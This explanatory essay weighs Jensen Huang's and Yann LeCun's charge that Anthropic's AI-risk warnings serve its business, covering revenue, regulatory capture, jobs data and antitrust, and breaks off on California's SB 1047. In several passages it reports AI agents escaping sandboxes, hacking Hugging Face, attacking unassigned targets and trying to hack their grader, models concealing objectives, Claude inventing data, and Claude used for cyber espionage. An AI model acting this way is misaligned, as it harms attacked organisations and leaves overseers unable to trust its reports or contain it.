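# Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and the Charge That Anthropic's Safety Warnings Serve Its Business

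## Anthropic's warnings and the charge against them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that advanced AI could put large numbers of people out of work, help attackers and escape human control, and he wants governments to act before that happens. Several prominent people in the industry say that he exaggerates and that Anthropic profits from the exaggeration. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of the chips used to train and run AI models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist in mid-2025, doubts that the industry can reach human-level AI without further breakthroughs.

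Huang and LeCun's quarrel with Anthropic mixes three questions: whether a warning is true, whether acting on it would benefit Anthropic, and whether Anthropic gives it for that reason. A warning that Anthropic profits from can still be accurate, and Anthropic can sincerely believe one that is wrong.

### The company and its revenue

Amodei was a research director at OpenAI, where he led the project that produced GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. He disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over issues such as when to release models, and in December 2020 he left with his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a handful of others. They founded Anthropic in early 2021. According to a 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology, they planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would press competitors to follow, and publish their findings, except for core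 technical details.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that leaves it ample room to make money but obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

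In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from companies that pay to use its models inside their own products. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in the twelve months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of all sales go through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for the same users.

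Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $16.96 billion, about twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts and charges for a donation-matching programme.

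Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion that July. By October 31, 2026, it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), with $10 billion of that added in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic therefore has a great deal to gain or lose from what governments do about AI.

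### What Anthropic warns of

The jobs forecast has drawn the most argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) interviewed Amodei in May 2025 and reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Those figures are the journalists' paraphrase. The closest Amodei comes in his own quoted words is a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios described this as one very possible outcome in his mind.

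The forecast is hard to score because Amodei said what "could" happen without giving a probability, and because its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. An absence of mass unemployment in 2026 therefore counts against the early end of the range but does not rule out the later years. Amodei repeated the warning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though Fortune (2026) observed that July that his framing of AI's effect on jobs had shifted considerably over the previous year.

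His company warns that people could misuse capable models to do harm. Anthropic described this risk to investors in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the prospectus's list of misuses, which included "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". Anthropic added that attackers had already used AI to find software vulnerabilities and generate malware, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

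Loss of control is a separate danger that doesn't require a malicious user. Anthropic told investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder for the company to measure. Anthropic also relies on Claude for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work. In its first amendment to the prospectus, as Rijo noted, Anthropic added that AI may "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%.

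Anthropic wants governments to set binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It has backed specific bills and supports export controls on advanced chips bound for China. In 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He also suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own premises without waiting for others, but it wants the rest of the pacing plan to bind the whole industry.

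### Regulatory capture and the cost of compliance

Critics call this programme an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. By this definition, a rule is not capture just because it benefits Anthropic. A firm or industry must have shaped it for its own benefit, and it must fail to serve the public.

The usual mechanism is a cost that does not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write safety plans, hire auditors and file reports, and that this costs each of them $5 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while a developer with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. If each had been keeping 20% of revenue as profit, the start-up would go from a $4 million profit to a $1 million loss, while the large developer's profit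 would fall from $4 billion to $3.995 billion.

If lawmakers exempt firms with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and the law no longer protects the large developer from its competition. The disadvantage moves to firms just above that threshold. The table shows the burden as a share of revenue, with a 3% levy like Amodei's token tax for comparison.

| Yearly revenue | $5m cost, no exemption | $5m cost, firms under $500m exempt | 3% levy on revenue |
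|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% | 3% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% | 3% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% | 3% |

With the exemption, the $600 million firm's relative burden is still 33 times the giant's, but at less than 1% of revenue it is unlikely to ruin the firm. The levy gives larger firms no advantage. The accusation of capture therefore depends on how a particular law spreads its costs, and the general claim that Anthropic favours regulation is too vague to support it.

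Some burdens are not financial. A law might require that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic runs Claude on servers and sells access, so it could comply cheaply. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, could not comply however much it spent, because nobody can recall the copies. An exemption for small firms would spare small open-weight developers but not large ones.

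The same $5 million would have taken 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, but it is about 0.006% of its October 2026 run-rate. The suspicion that Anthropic can afford rules that others cannot has therefore become more plausible as its sales have grown, whatever Amodei believes.

### Three versions of the charge

A warning that a product might replace half of all junior office workers also advertises it as very good at office work. Axios summarised the critics' response as "You're just hyping it up", and noted that Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. Amodei replied that sceptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not address the accusation about motive.

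The charge fits the jobs forecast best, since employers may take the forecast as a promise of lower wage bills. It fits warnings about loss of control much less well, because hearing that such models may hide their objectives gives a bank no obvious reason to buy one. Warnings that cluster around product launches, go beyond Anthropic's own test results or stay fixed as contrary data accumulate would support the charge. Warnings that cost sales would weaken it, as would a willingness to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic has shown such willingness at least once, in July 2026, when its head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune saw the essay as in sharp tension with the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive.

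If the warnings are a sales technique, they should be prominent in the prospectus, where Anthropic is selling its own shares. Readers disagree about how strong they are there. Nolan called the risk section perhaps the wildest that any company going public has produced. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, that counts against the advertising theory, but also against the expectation that Anthropic will warn every audience with equal force. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the section's 94 pages prove little about whether the warnings are sincere.

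One charge is that Anthropic's warnings are a way to burden rivals, which would be regulatory capture in the strict sense. An Nvidia spokesperson made this accusation to Big Technology in 2025, saying that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Some people outside the industry share the worry, including some who want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

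Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in the text of bills and the record of lobbying. It would count against Anthropic if it had pressed for rules with heavy fixed costs, resisted exemptions for small firms, or sought requirements that only closed models can meet. It would count in Anthropic's favour if it had supported such exemptions, or rules whose costs fall mainly on itself and its largest competitors. The token tax is an example of such a rule. Amodei said of it, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest", and the arithmetic supports him, although an idea raised in an interview costs the company nothing until it becomes law.

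Anthropic's insistence that the whole industry slow down together is harder to interpret, because a company that sincerely feared a race and one that wanted to restrict its rivals would both ask for a law requiring it. Even the sincere company would refuse to slow down alone, since it would lose customers to less careful rivals without stopping the race.

Some critics say Anthropic's warnings amount to a case for leaving AI to a few companies. Huang said in 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said that AI should benefit everyone and "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". In his defence, Amodei says he wants a "race to the top", in which other developers copy Anthropic's safety practices.

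That defence can be checked. Huang's reading would be supported by a proposal for licences that only a handful of firms could obtain, or by a general campaign against open-weight models. It would be weakened if Anthropic published its safety methods in enough detail for competitors to use, or if the legal standards were ones a new firm could meet. The small number of frontier developers is not evidence by itself, since the cost of computing keeps most firms out even without regulation.

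### Benefit, motive and the critics' own interests

Showing that Anthropic gains from its warnings does not show why it gives them. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is still real. A benefit is evidence of motive only to the extent that a sincere company would have acted differently, and a sincere company and a cynical one would both do much of what Anthropic does. The informative cases are those where the two would act differently, usually because the position costs money or was taken before there was a chance to profit from it.

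Amodei's history offers some evidence of the second kind. He co-wrote a paper on how AI could behave badly while he was at Google, and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. But Big Technology reported that even at OpenAI, some colleagues saw his focus on safety as a way to gain control of the company.

The clearest case of Anthropic's safety stance hurting its business is its dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August, lost before a divided appeals panel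 in September, and has asked the full court to rehear the case. It told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A firm that cared only about sales would probably have given way. But the dispute is about limits on how customers use Claude, so it is weaker evidence about why Amodei predicts mass unemployment.

The critics have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict, and LeCun worked for Meta when it was a leading publisher of open-weight models, which strict rules could have hampered. These interests are a good reason to check the two men's claims against independent evidence, but not to dismiss them. If interests were enough to dismiss a claim, Anthropic's warnings could be dismissed too, without anyone looking at the labour market or the security record.

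## Jensen Huang on jobs, doomsday predictions and motives

In June 2025, soon after Axios published Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, Huang took a question about it at the VivaTech trade show in Paris. He said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, according to Nolan (2025) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. Huang said Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it", "so expensive, nobody else should do it", and so powerful that "everyone will lose their jobs", and that Anthropic should therefore be the only company building it.

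Huang believed that openness makes AI safer, and that nobody should build it "in a dark room" and then vouch for its safety. He accepted that everyone's job would change and that some jobs would disappear, but argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI. It pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would bind every AI developer, including Anthropic. Seven weeks later, on the Big Technology podcast, Amodei called Huang's claim "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

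### Huang's version of Amodei's views

Huang's summary is a caricature. A "race to the top" requires rivals that keep building, and a transparency standard for all developers assumes there will be several. Amodei came closest to Huang's version on the same podcast, when he said that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are trustworthy and sincere. He said he had co-founded Anthropic because he found rivals lacking in this respect. A listener could fairly conclude that Amodei trusts himself more than his competitors, but not that he wants them to stop building AI.

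Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, partly because of the price of Nvidia's chips. Huang presented this fact as Amodei's opinion about who should be in the industry, but it doesn't show that Amodei wants to keep other companies out.

Amodei had spoken of unemployment of 10 to 20%. Huang's later versions of the forecast varied. In May 2026 he rejected the loss of 50% of entry-level jobs, which is close to the original. In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI destroying "half of the American jobs" was "complete nonsense". In a US labour force of about 170 million, 20% unemployment would mean 34 million people out of work, while half of all jobs would be roughly 80 million. Rejecting the larger figure does not show that Amodei is wrong about the smaller one, though he may be.

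Huang and Amodei disagree about openness. Amodei called open source a "red herring" because reading the numbers that make up a published large language model does not reveal how it will behave. This rebuts the idea that a published model can be checked like ordinary software, but not Huang's better point that more outsiders can test a model if they can run it themselves.

### From scaring people to ulterior reasons

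Huang's criticism grew harsher during 2026. In March he objected to the tone of the warnings. When asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract talks with the Pentagon, he called the desire to warn people "really terrific" and added that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

By May, Huang was criticizing the people who predict catastrophe. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy think tank, that chief executives who make such predictions adopt a "God complex" and think they know everything. He named no one, and he still thought the people giving the warnings were trying to help. Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* that Huang worried they would frighten graduates away from software engineering just as the United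 States needed more engineers.

In July Huang suggested that some companies hoped the government would create regulations "to their advantage", Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). In a September interview with CBS, he said of the people predicting the end of the world that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added, "I don't know what their motives are", Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

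In four months, Huang went from accusing Amodei of overconfidence to accusing him of self-interest, which raises the possibility that Amodei doesn't believe what he says. Huang explained to CBS that the warnings made "no sense" to him coming from the people who are building the technology. He is right to find this puzzling, because someone who thinks a product might destroy humanity would normally not make it.

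Amodei (2026) answered the puzzle that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that staying out of the field either deprives people of the benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", so Anthropic tries to build carefully and make safety something companies compete on. The argument is convenient for the head of an AI company, and it would justify almost any amount of building. But it offers an explanation other than hidden motives, and Huang would have to rule it out for his inference to work.

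Amodei had already responded to the accusation of "doom marketing" in June. He told Bloomberg that he discusses remedies in every interview, and blamed social media for cutting his remarks into three-second clips, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). "No doom is coming", he said, though he remained as concerned as before. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he had told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

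In June Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These remedies make it harder to argue that Amodei only wants to frighten people, but they don't refute the charge that his warnings are marketing, since a company can advertise its product's power while proposing help for the people that product displaces.

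In August, Amodei also responded to the charge of regulatory capture, though he was answering other critics. He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026).

### Zero per cent

Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. A person could accept both this and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, because Amodei's estimate is not tied to that year.

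A few days later the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, who had put the chance of societal collapse at 10 to 20%. Huang said that the number was not grounded in science and that it did not become scientific because a scientist said it. Hinton would largely agree, since he called such estimates a "wild guess" in August, as Scribner (2026) noted in *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*. But evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10% is also too weak to support an estimate of zero over any long period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the probability is not fixed, because the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

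Huang also told Klein that the track record of AI doomers was "horrible". Track record is a reasonable test for predictions of job losses or cyberattacks, but it can't work for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Huang's most forceful argument was about consistency. He said that if the labs insist that nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. This challenges anyone who sells a product while describing it as uncontrollable. Amodei's position is that control is uncertain and that developers need time to improve it, which supports slowing down more directly than closing the labs. Huang's remark is also hard to reconcile with his opposition to new laws, since the government would need some legal power to shut a lab.

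Huang and Amodei met at a White House lunch on September 29. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, reports that Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and that he replied that it was important to be honest. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of AI safety principles, which Huang had helped to promote among the labs. If the account is right, Amodei defended his warnings in private, to colleagues who wanted him to drop them and had no reason to be impressed by advertising. That is mild evidence that he was sincere, though he could have expected his words to leak.

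### The laws the labs want relief from

Huang's view of regulation also hardened. He had long opposed separate rules in each state, which he said would "drag this industry into a halt" (TechRadar, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*). In June 2026 he still saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). Three months later, at the software company Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

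Huang said instead that a company with doubts about a product's safety should not release it, and that market forces would play their part, according to *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. This leaves the judgement to the developer and assumes that the danger begins at release. Nvidia's own staff have described a case where it began earlier, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Nvidia vice president said that Nvidia's new security software could have stopped the breach if frontier labs had been using it when they evaluated their models.

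Huang told CBS that the labs really want "to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than new legislation.

The first half of this is wrong, because in June Amodei had asked for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The second half is right about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make certain agreements that restrain trade. If rival developers agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if rival manufacturers agreed to cut production. A safety motive does not automatically make such an agreement legal.

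Anthropic had earlier asked regulators how far developers may coordinate on safety under current law. In June 2026 it raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, and Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei went further in his September essay, saying that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

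On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down AI development. They seek triple damages and a court order. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. But Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake.

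How much antitrust relief the companies want is disputed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in his essay, but AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies would be protecting themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) favour safety talks but called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, a broad exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds.

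The scope matters because different exemptions would protect different conduct. Letting engineers from rival labs compare notes on a dangerous model does customers little harm, but letting the labs agree on the pace of improvement could spare each of them an expensive race and preserve their current ranking. Amodei's waiver would not provide immunity from lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed, which is a separate matter from either exemption. Huang's phrase "the laws we do have" blurs the distinction between such exemptions and that immunity.

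Congress could also slow development by imposing the same limits on every frontier developer, so competitors would not need to make a private pact. Amodei has asked for such legislation. By opposing all new laws, Huang rejects the kind of slowdown that would least need the relief he objects to.

### Jobs so far

Huang is optimistic about jobs because he distinguishes a job's task from its purpose. He says a software engineer's task is writing code but the purpose is solving problems, and that cheaper code will let people attempt far more of them. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project that the world needs a trillion lines of code, while pessimists assume that demand is fixed at a billion lines a day. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox. When steam engines used coal more efficiently, Britain burned more of it because people found more uses for steam.

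Whether this saves jobs depends on how much demand grows. If AI lets each engineer produce ten times as much code, employers will need twice as many engineers if customers want twenty times as much code, but only half as many if customers want five times as much. Huang's argument also assumes that people will still be needed to find the problems that the code solves. If AI learns to do that too, demand can grow enormously without creating many jobs. Amodei says that he devoted five pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* to the difference between tasks and jobs, so both men accept the distinction but disagree about how far it will protect workers.

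Huang estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years, and data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. These are good reasons to doubt that programming is about to vanish. But a count of jobs created leaves out jobs lost elsewhere, and a company that grows after adopting AI may be taking business from competitors that shrink.

More worrying evidence comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. In November 2026 they calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers name AI as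 a possible cause.

A loss of entry-level jobs would probably start like this, with employers leaving junior posts empty. But the timing suggests the decline had other causes too. It began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do little office work unaided and US interest rates had just risen steeply. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate.

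The gap is also small compared with Amodei's forecast. Even if AI had caused all of it and every missing worker were unemployed, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 17 million people out of work.

These figures are compatible with the July essay in which Anthropic's Peter McCrory saw no material effect of AI on US unemployment. A graduate who can't find office work and takes a restaurant job is worse off but does not count as unemployed. Total employment has grown by 3.7 million since April 2023, according to Burning Glass, so Huang is right that mass unemployment has not arrived.

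Huang cannot yet say that Amodei's forecast won't come true, because it has almost three and a half years left to run. Amodei repeated the figures to ABC News in June 2026, with 10 to 20% unemployment alongside economic growth of 5 to 10% a year. The fair test is still the original deadline of May 2030, because no data could ever count against him if every repetition restarted the five years.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

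Nvidia could lose chip sales because of a slowdown in AI training, public fear that puts businesses off AI, or the export controls that Anthropic supports. Huang therefore has a reason to play down the dangers of AI, whether or not he believes in them.

Nvidia can also profit from fear of AI. As Hong (2026) observed in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, companies that worry about rogue AI agents will spend more on security, which also needs computing power. Huang has suggested that some of the doom talk is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry. Five days after his interview with Klein appeared, Nvidia launched a platform for keeping AI agents under control. One part confines an agent to an isolated environment, and another runs on Nvidia's own processors and can stop an agent that tries to get out. Huang said at the launch that AI would fulfil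 its potential only "if we solve AI safety". By the reasoning he applies to the labs, this too could be marketing. The simpler explanation is that Nvidia saw a real problem and a chance to sell a solution, and the same explanation could apply to Anthropic.

Nvidia also has a stake in Anthropic's success. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, and it benefits when Anthropic buys more computing power. If Amodei's warnings helped to sell Claude, Nvidia would profit as an investor and as a supplier. Huang's attacks on Anthropic therefore run against one of his company's interests, which makes them slightly more credible. The effect is slight because $10 billion is only 0.2% of Nvidia's market value, which was roughly $5 trillion in June 2026. Even if the stake had grown tenfold, Nvidia would have far more to lose from a general slowdown in AI than from a bad year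 at Anthropic.

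## Yann LeCun on exaggerated dangers, and the laws Anthropic has sought

LeCun's quarrel with Anthropic starts from his view that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are far from human-level intelligence because they plan poorly and have no reliable understanding of the physical world. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that debate about AI threatening humanity's existence was very premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. On this view, the failures of today's models are engineering faults that engineers can fix.

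Later that month, he made the political half of his case on X, accusing Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture. He feared that frightened governments would ban open AI development and leave a few companies in control of AI. If most people get their information through AI assistants, those companies would have great influence over what the public reads and believes. This would be a serious harm even if everyone who asked for the rules meant well.

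According to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, builds world models, systems meant to learn how physical environments behave. AMI Labs gains if investors decide language models are a dead end. But LeCun held that opinion years before he had a company to promote, so he probably started the company because of it.

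LeCun's technical argument is strongest against predictions that a superhuman AI will soon escape control. It is much weaker against warnings about cyberattacks, because a model can break into a computer network without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

### Leaky sandboxes and a deluded chief executive

In an interview published on October 1, 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about that year's rogue AI incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to confine a model during testing. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

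Amodei described the same incident differently in his September essay. He wrote that the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and that they tried to hack the system that was grading them. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked anyone. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident itself did little economic harm.

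LeCun may still be right that better containment would have prevented the breach. He also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, governments seem to have little reason to leave containment to the labs, and a stronger case for outside inspection than for having no rules.

LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He linked Amodei to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has devoted much attention to the risks of AI, though Amodei denies being an adherent. In November 2025, before these remarks, LeCun had told the US senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him, and were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". That accusation implies that those people knew they were exaggerating the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the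 claim that Amodei is deluded and so believes his own warnings.

LeCun could reconcile the two by arguing that Amodei sincerely believes AI is dangerous and therefore lobbies for rules that happen to favour his company. Those rules would harm open models just as much whatever his motive, but LeCun would have to give up the suggestion that Amodei is deceiving people.

He also told Fortune that saying AI can kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If that is true, the warnings are a poor way to sell Claude. They might still help get laws passed, since frightened voters put pressure on legislators, and a company might accept lost sales in exchange for a protected market. LeCun's accusation is therefore consistent with his remark about marketing only if the laws Anthropic wants would protect it from competition.

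### The espionage report

LeCun made the "dubious studies" remark after Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

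Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Such reports normally include indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic published none, named no victims and did not show its evidence for blaming China. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the claims were bold but lacked verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in all, often several per second.

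The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. If people carry out five of a campaign's 50 steps, AI has done the other 90%, but those five might include choosing the target and deciding what to steal. The percentage would be the same whether the people were directing the AI or merely approving its plans.

Anthropic stood to gain from the report, in which it argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it essential for defence. But it also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Such admissions would be unusual in an advertisement.

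Later evidence has shown that AI models can break into computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. LeCun dismissed the alarm over that model as the "Mythos drama". In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

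LeCun's complaint about insecure sandboxes does not address this point, because a badly built sandbox cannot give a model the skill to break into another organisation's systems. One breach does not show how well such agents would do against a well-guarded network. Still, the agents were OpenAI's, so nobody can attribute the breach to Anthropic's marketing.

The breach does not confirm what Anthropic wrote about September 2025. If no model could beat the institute's small test network until the following April, readers have some reason to be cautious about how independently Claude was working seven months earlier. Anthropic had not claimed that Claude worked alone, and it reported few successful intrusions, so the two accounts are compatible. Anthropic is still the only source for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% estimate. LeCun could reasonably call the study dubious in 2025, but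 by December 2026 its weaknesses were no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger it described.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow it, in particular by removing penalties for inadequate precautions where no harm had yet occurred. After amendments, Anthropic wrote in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest models.

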